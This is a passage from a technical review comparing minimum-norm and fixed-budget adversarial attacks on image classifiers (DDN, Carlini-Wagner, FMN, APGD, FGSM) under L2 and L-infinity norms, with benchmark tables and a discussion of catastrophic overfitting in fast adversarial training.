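| MNIST | DeepFool | 75.4% | 1.969 | 2.291 | 98 | – |
| MNIST | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 1.456 | 1.451 | 100 | 1.5 |
| MNIST | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 1.424 | 1.434 | 1,000 | 14.9 |
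| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, short | 99.8% | 0.173 | 0.162 | 91 | 4.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, full | 100% | 0.154 | 0.145 | 36,009 | 1,793 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeepFool | 99.7% | 0.180 | 0.150 | 25 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 100 steps | 100% | 0.150 | 0.133 | 100 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 0.148 | 0.132 | 1,000 | 47.6 |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner, short | 100% | 0.986 | 0.959 | 48 | 287 |
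| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner, full | 100% | 0.469 | 0.398 | 21,309 | 127,756 |
| ImageNet | DeepFool | 98.5% | 0.380 | 0.266 | 41 | – |
| ImageNet | DDN, 100 steps | 99.6% | 0.383 | 0.323 | 100 | 594 |
| ImageNet | DDN, 1,000 steps | 100% | 0.362 | 0.319 | 1,000 | 5,934 |

With 100 steps, DDN's average perturbation was 4% longer than the full Carlini-Wagner attack's on MNIST, 3% shorter on CIFAR-10 and 18% shorter on ImageNet. On ImageNet, DDN took ten minutes and the Carlini-Wagner attack took 35 hours. Running DDN ten times as long shortened its perturbations by only 2% on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and by 6% on ImageNet.

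The Carlini-Wagner attack had probably not converged on ImageNet, so its result there is a poor guide to what a penalty method can do. DeepFool's median perturbation norm was a third lower after only 41 gradients, which would have been impossible if the Carlini-Wagner attack had found the smallest adversarial perturbation for every photograph. Early stopping may have prevented convergence, since it ended the search after an average of 21,309 gradients out of a possible 90,000.

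DDN's median perturbation on ImageNet was also 20% larger than DeepFool's, even with 1,000 steps. Some of this gap may come from rounding, which can erase much of a perturbation this small when it is spread across a large photograph. Rony and colleagues rounded DDN's images but mention no rounding for the other attacks.

The short Carlini-Wagner runs allow a fairer comparison with DDN at equal computation. Their perturbations were 9% longer than DDN's on MNIST and 15% longer on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet they were more than two and a half times as long, though early stopping cut those runs to 48 gradients. Rony and colleagues tuned the short version on targeted attacks, which may have put it at a disadvantage in this untargeted test. DDN, however, used the same settings on all three datasets.

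The ranking also depends on the network. On the undefended WRN-28-10, the full Carlini-Wagner attack found shorter perturbations than 1,000 steps of DDN, with a mean norm of 0.134 against 0.143. On the networks with the Madry defence, DDN found shorter perturbations, with a mean norm of 1.84 against 2.08 on MNIST and 0.673 against 0.691 on CIFAR-10.

### Targeted attacks and the 2018 challenge

In the targeted experiments, Rony and colleagues aimed at all nine wrong classes for each MNIST and CIFAR-10 image, and at 100 random classes for each ImageNet image. The last column of the table gives results only for the class that was hardest to reach for each image. Every attack in the table succeeded at least 99.5% of the time.

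| Dataset | Attack | Mean norm, all targets | Mean norm, hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner, full | 1.948 | 2.537 |
| MNIST | DDN, 100 steps | 1.976 | 2.601 |
| MNIST | DDN, 1,000 steps | 1.951 | 2.535 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini-Wagner, full | 0.280 | 0.391 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 100 steps | 0.293 | 0.417 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDN, 1,000 steps | 0.287 | 0.405 |
| ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner, full | 0.96 | 2.22 |
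| ImageNet | DDN, 100 steps | 1.026 | 1.707 |
| ImageNet | DDN, 1,000 steps | 0.844 | 1.224 |

On CIFAR-10, DDN stayed 2% to 4% behind the Carlini-Wagner attack even with 1,000 steps. On ImageNet, the claim by Rony and colleagues that 100 steps of DDN are enough to beat it holds for the hardest target, but over all targets DDN's perturbations were 7% longer. Rony and colleagues also took the Carlini-Wagner figures for ImageNet from Carlini and Wagner's own paper, so the two attacks were tested on different photographs.

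DDN's advantage at 100 steps is clearest in its success rate. It reached the hardest target for 99.5% of ImageNet photographs, while the short Carlini-Wagner attack did so for only 66.2%.

Rony and colleagues also used their methods in the Adversarial Vision Challenge at NeurIPS 2018. They report coming first in untargeted attacks and third in both targeted attacks and robust models. The challenge was black-box, so a gradient attack like DDN had to run on a substitute network, in the hope that its perturbations would also fool the target. The attack rankings therefore depend on the choice of substitute as well as on the attack, and they are weak evidence about how much computation the separation saves.

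### Comparisons at equal cost

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with four other L2 attacks after 1,000 forward passes each. They first chose one setting per attack for the whole dataset, then let each attack use the best of 10 to 16 runs for each picture. Each table cell gives the two median norms in that order. The Madry networks here were trained against L-infinity attacks.

| Attack | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, Madry | MNIST, interval-trained | CIFAR-10, Madry | CIFAR-10, DDN-trained |
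|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 1.54 / 1.45 | 1.59 / 1.36 | 16.30 / 2.97 | 0.77 / 0.66 | 1.06 / 0.94 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.63 / 1.49 | 5.15 / 4.22 | – | 0.86 / 0.67 | 0.99 / 0.91 |
| Brendel-Bethge | 1.75 / 1.43 | 1.82 / 1.34 | 4.57 / 1.61 | 0.86 / 0.63 | 1.10 / 0.91 |
| DDN | 1.47 / 1.46 | 2.01 / 1.71 | 1.15 / 0.79 | 0.66 / 0.64 | 0.91 / 0.91 |
| FMN | 1.61 / 1.41 | 1.42 / 1.23 | 1.56 / 0.94 | 0.67 / 0.61 | 0.91 / 0.91 |

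The Carlini-Wagner attack has no median on the interval-trained network, presumably because it failed on more than half of the digits. With a single setting, DDN and FMN perform almost equally on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST each clearly outperforms the other on some networks. The other three attacks depend more on tuning. This matters because few people run an attack 16 times per image.

Pintor and colleagues also counted the forward passes that each attack needed to come within 10% of its own final result. On the undefended MNIST network, DDN needed 12 and the Carlini-Wagner attack needed 110. On the CIFAR-10 network with the Madry defence, they needed 13 and 67. Across the six networks with counts for both attacks, the Carlini-Wagner attack needed between 2 and 22 times as many passes as DDN. DDN's advantage here is far smaller than the factor of several hundred in the original experiment, but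 the two comparisons measure different things, because the Carlini-Wagner attack's own final result was often worse than DDN's.

A pass takes about the same time in most of these attacks. On the CIFAR-10 Madry network, a pass took 24.1 milliseconds for DDN, 24.9 for FMN and 25.9 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. FAB, which needs a gradient for every class, took 84.3.

In the ALMA paper, Rony and colleagues claim that their attack is competitive with the best attacks for each distance and needs similar or less computation. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) later tested ALMA, DDN and many other attacks under a common limit. It ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, including 42 implementations for L2, on the full CIFAR-10 test set, and a smaller selection on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. All attacks used their default settings where the limit allowed.

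The benchmark limits each attack to 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or one backward pass. Most attacks use one of each per step, so they can run for 1,000 steps. The benchmark wraps the network in code that counts queries and, once an attack reaches the limit, returns the correct label and a zero gradient so that the attack can't make further progress. This code also saves the shortest successful perturbation, since some implementations return only their last one.

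The benchmark scores each attack by the area A under its robustness curve. It builds a reference curve from the shortest perturbation that any attack found for each image. If the reference curve reaches zero at ε₀ and has area A*, and ρ(0) is the accuracy on unaltered images, the score is

(ρ(0)ε₀ − A) / (ρ(0)ε₀ − A*),

with both areas measured from 0 to ε₀. Suppose the best known distances for five inputs are 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4. Then ε₀ = 1.4, ρ(0)ε₀ = 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12 and A* = 0.6. An attack that finds 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1.0 and 1.6 has A = 0.63 and scores 94%. (The 1.6 counts as 1.4 because the area stops there.) If the attack failed on the fourth input instead of finding 1.0, its score would fall to 79%. The score therefore punishes failures severely but hardly registers perturbations that are a little too long. It is also relative to the attacks in the benchmark, so even 100% would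 not prove that an attack had found the nearest mistakes.

The table shows L2 scores on the five CIFAR-10 networks and the mean of those scores. One network has a certified defence, another uses adversarial training meant to generalise to unseen attacks, a third has a defence that obscures its gradients, and a fourth uses adversarial training with extra generated images.

| Attack | Undefended | Certified | Unseen attacks | Obscured gradients | Extra images | Mean |
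|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN, no rounding | 98.0 | 88.7 | 98.0 | 83.2 | 96.6 | 92.9 |
| APGD | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 | 92.9 |
| PDGD | 97.9 | 82.3 | 97.7 | 84.0 | 96.8 | 91.7 |
| FMN | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 | 90.8 |
| DDN, with rounding | 93.3 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 83.2 | 96.3 | 88.5 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.0 | 58.2 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 94.4 | 81.8 |
| ALMA | 98.9 | 82.8 | 62.5 | 37.6 | 98.4 | 76.0 |
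| FAB | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 75.4 |
| DeepFool | 67.2 | 57.6 | 27.1 | 0.9 | 50.0 | 40.6 |

DDN tied for first place with APGD on CIFAR-10 and ranked first alone on ImageNet. It placed first on CIFAR-10 because it did fairly well on every network. ALMA scored higher on the undefended network and the one with extra images, but did badly on two of the others. The top-ranked version of DDN leaves out the rounding that Rony and colleagues used in their paper. With rounding, DDN's mean score falls to 88.5%, below FMN's.

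APGD took 709 seconds on the network with extra images, and DDN took 278. The difference comes from the code, because another implementation of APGD took 277 seconds on the same network and scored 95.7%, close to the original's 96.0%. APGD used fewer queries than DDN, about 1,530 per image compared with 1,996.

Jérôme Rony and Maura Pintor, first authors on the DDN and FMN papers respectively, co-wrote the benchmark, so it is not independent of the attacks it ranks. However, its code is public, and its results don't obviously favour their attacks, since Rony's other attack, ALMA, came well behind on CIFAR-10.

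The query limit is a bigger problem for the comparison with Carlini-Wagner. Most implementations of that attack allow 10,000 steps for each value of C, but Cinà and colleagues had to fit the whole search into about 1,000. The attack still came within two points of DDN on the undefended network, so most of the 36,009 gradients it used in the original CIFAR-10 experiment were probably unnecessary. The benchmark doesn't test runs of 100 steps, where DDN had its clearest advantage.

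### What more computation buys

Scionis and colleagues studied how best to allocate a larger query budget. They gave each attack in their pool up to 1,000 queries per run and added two kinds of repeat run. Restarts begin from a random perturbation. Targeted runs aim at one of the nine most likely wrong classes, but any wrong label counts as a success. Their greedy procedure repeatedly chose the extra queries that raised the average score most per query, and it left DDN out of the L2 ensembles.

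| Total queries | First runs | Restarts | Targeted runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2,300 | 1,700 | 0 |
| 8,000 | 2,800 | 3,000 | 2,200 |
| 12,000 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 |

Repeat runs take 43% of the smallest budget and 73% of the largest. They could help because the first runs had not converged, or because those runs had settled on boundary points that are not the nearest. The allocation in the smallest ensemble suggests that the second reason matters more. PDGD's first run gets only 400 of the 1,000 queries available to it, while its restarts get 1,000, so restarting was a better use of queries than continuing. This is what one would expect if the distance to the boundary has many local minima.

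These minima probably differ little in length. On 13 networks that the procedure had not used, increasing the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries raised the mean score from 98.8% to 99.6%. The differences can still matter at a particular perturbation size. One ImageNet network had a robust accuracy of 20.3% at ε = 3 under AutoAttack, the set of four attacks that *RobustBench* uses. The ensembles lowered this to 16.8% with 4,000 queries and 15.5% with 12,000.

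DDN has no random start, so the procedure could not run it with restarts. This may partly explain why DDN is missing from the ensembles, but ALMA has no restarts either, and it is in all three with its full 1,000 queries.

The older experiments also suggest that DDN misses shorter perturbations on some networks. When Rony and colleagues kept the shortest perturbation that DDN, DeepFool or the Carlini-Wagner attack found for each digit on the MNIST Madry network, the mean norm was 1.69, 8% below DDN's 1.84. On the MNIST Madry network that Pintor and colleagues attacked, choosing DDN's starting norm and number of steps separately for each digit reduced the median norm from 2.01 to 1.71. On the CIFAR-10 Madry network, the same tuning reduced it only from 0.66 to 0.64.

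### What causes the saving?

The full Carlini-Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 used about 4,000 gradients for each of its nine values of C. DDN avoids the search over C, which by itself would reduce the number of gradients by a factor of nine. A further factor of 40 comes from taking 100 steps instead of 4,000, though the benchmark results suggest that the Carlini-Wagner attack could also have worked with far fewer steps.

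Attacks can also avoid the search without separating direction from norm. ALMA and PDGD adjust a penalty weight during a single run, and on the undefended CIFAR-10 network they scored 98.9% and 97.9%, compared with 98.0% for DDN. This suggests that on undefended networks the main saving probably comes from adapting to each picture within one run, whether the attack adapts a norm or a weight.

Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all of the best attacks normalise or project the gradient, and that none of the top-ranked ones uses a fixed step size. Only some use momentum. These findings are correlations, because the comparison was between complete attacks, and differences between implementations can be larger than those between algorithms. On the undefended CIFAR-10 network, the basic iterative method, an early fixed-budget attack, scored 97.4% in one software library and 34.2% in another.

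Comparing DDN with FMN gives some further evidence, because the two attacks are similar. Pintor and colleagues tested all their changes to DDN together, and their medians show a mixed combined effect under L2. Of these changes, only the linear estimate was tested separately, in a preliminary test by Mura and colleagues, and it made little difference in the end. The two versions of DDN in AttackBench isolate the effect of rounding, which lowered the score by 15.6 points on one network and did not change it on another.

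None of these comparisons isolates the effect of gradient normalisation, the step schedule or the norm update. Normalisation clearly matters for an attack that uses cross-entropy, but the Carlini-Wagner attack uses logits instead, so normalisation probably explains little of DDN's advantage over that attack.

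## Why does the L-infinity case behave differently?

The L-infinity norm limits each coordinate separately, so the steepest perturbation changes every pixel value by the full amount allowed and uses only the signs of the gradient's entries. An attack can still adjust size and direction separately under this norm, but rescaling the whole perturbation, as DDN does, can leave many coordinates well below the limit. L-infinity perturbations also tend to have a large L2 norm, which may help explain why fast training against them can suddenly fail.

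### The steepest direction under each norm

For a small perturbation δ, the loss rises by about g·δ, where g is the gradient of the loss at x. If the L2 norm of δ can be at most ε, the best perturbation again points along the gradient: δ = εg/‖g‖₂, which raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂. If instead each coordinate can change by at most ε, the attacker can choose every coordinate independently. The product gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has the same sign as gᵢ and size ε, so the best perturbation is

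δ = ε sign(g), with g·δ = ε(|g₁| + … + |g_d|) = ε‖g‖₁.

The sum of absolute values, ‖g‖₁, is the L1 norm of g. Both results are cases of one rule about Lp norms, where ‖δ‖ₚ is the p-th root of the sum of |δᵢ|ᵖ. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) show in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that the strongest attack of Lp norm ε raises the loss, to first order, by ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q-norm is called the dual of the p-norm. L2 is its own dual, and the dual of L-infinity is L1.

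For the classifier with w = (3, 4) and margin 2, the L-infinity distance to the boundary is 2/(3 + 4) = 2/7, or about 0.286, and the perturbation −(0.286, 0.286) reaches the boundary. The shortest L2 perturbation, −(0.24, 0.32), has a larger L-infinity norm of 0.32. The L-infinity solution has an L2 norm of 0.404, slightly more than the minimum of 0.4.

These two directions are only 8 degrees apart because the two weights are similar in size. In general, the angle θ between the gradient and its sign vector satisfies

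cos θ = ‖g‖₁ / (√d ‖g‖₂).

If the entries of g follow a normal distribution, θ is about 37 degrees. If the gradient is concentrated in 1% of the pixel values, with equal entries there and almost nothing elsewhere, θ is 84 degrees. Nearly all of the L-infinity attack's Euclidean length then comes from changes to pixel values that hardly affect the loss. These changes don't limit how far the attack can move the other pixel values, because its budget applies to each value separately.

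The sign vector can also change abruptly. If noise changes a gradient from (3, 0.01) to (3, −0.01), the L2 direction turns by 0.4 degrees and the L-infinity direction by 90 degrees. The 90-degree turn would barely affect a linear loss, but in a deep network it produces a different perturbed image, where the loss may differ more.

### The fast gradient sign method and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, perturbs the input in a single step. It computes the gradient of the cross-entropy loss J at x and adds ε sign(∇J) to x. This perturbation would maximise the loss over the cube of permitted perturbations if the loss were linear there.

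Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. The L-infinity version commonly moves every coordinate by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign. It then projects δ onto the cube by clipping each coordinate to [−ε, ε]. With a limit of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a coordinate reaches its limit after four steps in the same direction. If the gradient's sign changes later, the coordinate can move back.

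### Rescaling on a sphere and in a cube

Rescaling a perturbation that lies outside the L2 ball to the ball's radius gives the nearest point in the ball. The L-infinity ball is a cube, so the nearest point is found by clipping each coordinate separately, which usually gives a different result from rescaling.

Suppose a linear loss has gradient (3, 1, 0.5), and a gradient step has brought δ to the same vector when the L-infinity limit is 1. Rescaling divides every coordinate by 3, while clipping reduces the first coordinate to 1 and leaves the others unchanged.

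| Method | Resulting δ | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling | (1, 0.33, 0.17) | 3.42 |
| Clipping | (1, 1, 0.5) | 4.25 |
| Best corner | (1, 1, 1) | 4.50 |

One more gradient step takes the clipped perturbation to (4, 2, 1), and clipping that gives the best corner. Rescaling never reaches this corner, because the rescaled perturbation already points along the gradient, so adding a multiple of the gradient doesn't change its direction.

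Rescaling can fall much further short on an image. Suppose one of the 3,072 gradient entries for a CIFAR-10 image is 10 and the rest are 1. Rescaling δ = g to an L-infinity norm of 1 leaves 3,071 coordinates at 0.1 and raises the loss by 317. Clipping raises it by 3,081, so rescaling misses about 90% of the possible increase because of a single large entry.

Stepping along the sign of the gradient would fix both examples, since the first step would point at the best corner. But rescaling would still slow the correction of a coordinate that has the wrong sign. If δ = (1, −1, 1) and the second coordinate should be positive, sign steps of 0.1 with clipping bring that coordinate to 1 in 20 steps. With rescaling, it reaches only 0.70 in the same number of steps.

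Pintor and colleagues similarly object that constant rescaling hinders exploration of nearby perturbations under norms other than L2, "especially sparse ones". By this they mean norms that favour changing few pixels, which L-infinity does not. They also state that DDN performs poorly under other norms, but their L-infinity comparison doesn't include DDN, so the evidence for L-infinity is mainly geometric.

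The FMN attack clips δ to the cube but still divides each gradient by its L2 norm. A step of L2 length 1, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 picture, changes each value by only 0.018. FMN's initial step sizes are therefore 10 to 1,000 for L-infinity, compared with 1 to 10 for L2. Such a large step pushes most coordinates of δ past their limits, and clipping then puts δ near the corner of the cube given by the gradient's signs. FMN's early steps are therefore close to sign steps, although the algorithm never computes a sign.

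### How L-infinity attacks compare

Pintor and colleagues compared FMN with the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) and Brendel-Bethge under the same limit of about 1,000 forward passes as for L2. Each cell gives the median L-infinity norm with one setting for the whole dataset, then with the best setting for each image.

| Attack | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, Madry | MNIST, interval-trained | CIFAR-10, Madry | CIFAR-10, DDN-trained |
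|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAB | 0.148 / 0.138 | 0.365 / 0.337 | 0.900 / 0.421 | 0.038 / 0.033 | 0.029 / 0.025 |
| Brendel-Bethge | 0.159 / 0.138 | 0.336 / 0.330 | 0.409 / 0.402 | 0.044 / 0.032 | 0.029 / 0.024 |
| FMN | 0.140 / 0.134 | 0.357 / 0.339 | 0.408 / 0.404 | 0.034 / 0.032 | 0.024 / 0.024 |

The paper's abstract says that FMN significantly outperforms existing L-infinity attacks, but its conclusion says only that it rivals them. When each picture gets its own setting, the medians for FMN and Brendel-Bethge differ by at most 3%, which supports the weaker claim. With a single setting, FMN is clearly better on CIFAR-10. It is also faster, taking 25 milliseconds per query on the CIFAR-10 Madry network, compared with 61 for Brendel-Bethge and 85 for FAB.

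In a separate test on ImageNet with a limit of 0.0004, FMN fooled a ResNet-18 on 55.2% of pictures and PGD on 51.0%. On a VGG16, both reached 49.0%. This limit is a tenth of one step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, so saving the pictures as ordinary image files would erase the perturbations.

In AttackBench, the best L-infinity attacks were versions of APGD. One version, APGD-t, aims at several wrong classes and keeps the best result. Cinà and colleagues tested 33 L-infinity implementations on CIFAR-10 and ten of them on ImageNet. They combined each fixed-budget attack with a search for the smallest successful ε, and used the same optimality score as for L2.

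| Rank | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | APGD-t (97.6%) | APGD-t (99.2%) |
| 2 | APGD (97.5%) | PDPGD (98.2%) |
| 3 | Basic iterative method (94.6%) | FMN |

FMN was not in the top five on CIFAR-10. FGSM scored 62.9% there, among the five worst attacks, even though the benchmark also searched for its best ε. A single gradient at the original image is therefore a poor guide under L-infinity too.

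The ranking does not show that adjusting the norm separately is a bad idea under L-infinity, because DDN has no L-infinity version and APGD had also tied with it for first place under L2 on CIFAR-10. Scores also depend heavily on implementation. On ImageNet, the original APGD code scored 39.1% under L-infinity, while another library's version scored 97.0%. The original uses cross-entropy loss by default and the other uses the difference of logits ratio, which may account for much of the gap.

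### Comparing budgets

A common L-infinity budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. A perturbation at a corner of that cube changes all 3,072 values by 8/255, so its L2 norm is

(8/255) × √3,072 = 1.74.

This is about three and a half times the L2 budget of 0.5 that Rony and colleagues use for CIFAR-10. A perturbation of L2 norm 0.5 changes each value by only about 2.3/255 if it is spread evenly. But an L2 attacker can also change a single value by 0.5, which is 16 times the L-infinity limit. Each budget therefore permits some perturbations that the other forbids, and accuracy under one can't be converted into accuracy under the other.

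Simon-Gabriel and colleagues propose matching budgets by the rule εₚ = ε∞ d^(1/p), which keeps the typical change per pixel the same. For L2 this gives ε₂ = √d ε∞. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) use the same conversion in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* to make their comparison fair. The resulting L2 ball contains the whole L-infinity cube and touches its corners, so the L2 attacker can use every perturbation available to the L-infinity attacker, as well as others. On a linear loss with normally distributed gradient entries, the matched L2 attack raises the loss about 25% more than the L-infinity attack does.

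### Does vulnerability grow with image size?

The choice of norm also affects whether larger images are easier to attack. Networks commonly start training with random weights whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of inputs. For a single neuron connected to all d pixel values, each gradient entry is then about 1/√d in size. The gradient's L2 norm therefore stays near 1 as d grows, while its L1 norm grows like √d.

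A fixed L2 budget thus has about the same first-order effect at every image size, but the effect of a fixed L-infinity budget grows like √d. This effect is predicted to be 9.3 times larger for an Inception v3 input, which has 268,203 values, than for a CIFAR-10 image. The difference disappears when the budgets are matched, because ε₂ then also grows like √d.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this growth holds at initialisation for a wide class of ReLU networks, almost regardless of architecture. In their experiments, the dependence on image size persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, though stronger regularisation weakened it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had earlier predicted growth in proportion to d, but did not account for the smaller weights.

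Other researchers attribute adversarial vulnerability to the data, and their proofs assume that the data are spread throughout a high-dimensional space. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues argue that photographs don't fit this assumption, because neighbouring pixels become more alike as resolution rises. This is a good reason to look for the cause in the networks, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' own proof covers only untrained networks and only the first-order effect of a perturbation.

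### Are L2 and L-infinity examples different in kind?

Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, trained two detectors to tell adversarial pictures from clean ones. One receives the gradient of the loss for the label that the network predicts, and the other receives the picture itself. They measured each detector by its AUC, which is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for guessing. These are their CIFAR-10 results for attacks made without knowledge of the detectors:

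| Attack | Norm | Gradient detector | Picture detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | L2 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | L2 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| DDN, untargeted | L2 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| FGSM | L-infinity | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| PGD, untargeted | L-infinity | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| PGD, targeted | L-infinity | 0.64 | 1.00 |

The gradient detector works because minimum-norm attacks stop close to the decision boundary, where the cross-entropy gradient is much larger than it is for most clean images. FGSM and PGD can push an image well past the boundary, until the gradient is small again, but they leave larger traces in the pixels.

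However, the attacks in this comparison differ in their objective as well as their norm. All the L2 attacks in the table minimise the perturbation, while all the L-infinity attacks use a fixed budget. A minimum-norm L-infinity attack such as FMN would also stop near the boundary, so the gradient detector would probably detect it too. The results are therefore better evidence about the effect of where an attack stops than about the effect of its norm.

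The detectors were also less reliable against attackers who knew about them. An informed targeted DDN attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 picture, with an average L2 norm of 0.618 instead of 0.45. Li and colleagues object that this attack took about 40 hours for 10,000 pictures, compared with one hour on the unprotected network. The attack was slow, but a modest increase in length was enough to remove the detectable difference. Untargeted DDN got past the defence on 94% of MNIST digits, but the norm rose from 0.787 to 10.252, a change large enough to be obvious.

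Wang and colleagues looked for a difference in how much networks trained on perturbed data rely on spurious features, such as a water background that usually appears with one kind of bird in the training pictures but doesn't define it. Earlier work had found that L2 adversarial training makes networks rely more on such features. Wang and colleagues report that L-infinity perturbations can reduce this reliance when the training data are moderately biased. A different effect is plausible because an L2 perturbation changes each feature in proportion to its weight in the classifier, while an L-infinity perturbation changes every feature by the same amount. However, their theory covers linear classifiers, and their experiments use synthetic data.

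In other settings the norm makes little difference. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, attacked networks that predict brain responses to pictures, and reported that all their L2 findings also hold for L-infinity.

### Catastrophic overfitting

FGSM is attractive for adversarial training because it needs only one gradient for each training picture, while PGD needs several. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that, to first order, training on a mixture of clean pictures and FGSM examples is the same as adding a penalty on the L1 norm of the loss gradient. With L2 attacks, the penalty is on the gradient's L2 norm. This equivalence holds only for small ε. With larger steps, a network can learn to classify the FGSM examples correctly while staying vulnerable elsewhere in the L-infinity cube.

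Researchers call the sudden version of this failure catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 8/255. The network's accuracy against ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one epoch (one pass through the training data), yet it still resisted FGSM. In three runs, the collapse came between epochs 19 and 21.

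Pan then saved the weights every 100 batches to look at the collapse more closely. Over one interval, accuracy against PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on clean pictures rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to zero. Robust accuracy after the collapse was still 86% when measured with a three-step attack with steps of 2/255. Anyone who monitors training with a weak attack could therefore mistake the collapse for an improvement.

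There are several competing explanations:

- *Abnormal examples.* *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that for some training pictures the single-step attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. A few of these cases appear before the collapse, and a penalty that discourages them prevents it.
- *A learned trigger.* *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a particular pattern.
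- *Forgotten features.* *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the network almost completely forgets features shared between classes.
- *Drifting weights.* Pan moved in a straight line from a running average of the weights to the collapsed weights. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. The loss therefore gives training almost no reason to reverse the change.

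These accounts are compatible because they describe the examples, the features and the weights during the same event. Signs that appear before the collapse are more useful for finding a cause than changes measured afterwards. The abnormal examples are one such sign. Pan found another, a fall in the cosine between the two attack directions from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before the collapse.

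The best-known remedy adds random noise to the picture before the FGSM step. *SORA* (2026) lists others that adapt the step size during training. Pan instead resets the weights to their running average whenever robustness on held-out pictures drops too far. With a stronger training method, the reset prevented the collapse in every run and gave 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, while half of the runs collapsed without it. The reset doesn't work with plain FGSM training, even though most of the evidence for the drift comes from that kind of training. Pan says the running average drifts there too.

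### Varying the norm between L2 and L-infinity

Mehouachi and Jabari noticed that catastrophic overfitting is more common in L-infinity training than in L2 training, and tried norms between the two. The steepest step of Lp norm ε has coordinates

δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ) (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(q−1).

At p = 2, δ is the normalised gradient, and as p grows it approaches the FGSM perturbation. For the gradient (3, 1, 0.5), the second coordinate of δ is 0.33 times the first at p = 2, 0.69 at p = 4 and 0.97 at p = 32.

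They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers) with fixed values of p and ε = 8/255. At p = 2 or 4, training was stable, but accuracy under 50-step PGD was only 20% to 40%. Setting p to 32 or more gave better robustness at first and then led to collapse. Training on CIFAR-10 worked up to about p = 16 to 32, while training on CIFAR-100 failed at 16.

Mehouachi and Jabari attribute the collapse to gradients concentrated in a few pixel values. They measure concentration by (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)², which ranges from 1, when only one entry is nonzero, to d, when all entries have equal magnitude. This measure fell sharply when the collapse began, so the angle θ between the gradient and its sign vector grew.

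Their adaptive method uses this angle to choose p separately for each training picture. It aims for a step whose angle from the gradient is (1 − β)θ, where β is a small number set in advance, and computes

q = 1 + (cos((1 − β)θ)/cos θ − 1)/ΔH.

ΔH measures how unevenly the gradient is spread. It is the sum of ρᵢ ln ρᵢ minus the average of ln ρᵢ, where ρᵢ = |gᵢ|/‖g‖₁. For the gradient (3, 1, 0.5), θ is 36 degrees and ΔH is 0.52. Setting β = 0.1 gives p of about 13, and β = 0.01 gives about 117, so the method stays fairly close to FGSM.

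N-FGSM starts from stronger noise than the random-start method and omits the clipping. For ImageNet, the model was a ResNet-50 fine-tuned for 15 epochs and tested with 50-step PGD and ten restarts. The table gives robust accuracy when training and testing use the same ε.

| Training method | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 6/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.2% | 25.9% | 0.08% |
| FGSM with random start | 36.9% | 25.1% | 16.5% |
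| N-FGSM | 38.1% | 26.3% | 17.1% |
| Adaptive norm | 37.9% | 28.4% | 19.8% |

The adaptive method avoided the collapse at 6/255 and did best at the two larger budgets. But the figures for the other three methods come from an earlier paper, so differences of two or three points may partly reflect the training set-up. On CIFAR-10, an adaptive version reached 49.62% under AutoAttack, within half a point of the best single-step methods in that benchmark. That version also used a noisy start and a consistency term, although Mehouachi and Jabari present the method as a way to avoid noise and regularisation.

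Lowering p also shortens the perturbation, which makes the cause of the improvement hard to identify. By their own formula, the greatest L2 norm of an Lp perturbation is ε d^(1/2 − 1/p). For CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255, this gives:

| p | Greatest L2 norm |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 1.05 |
| 32 | 1.35 |
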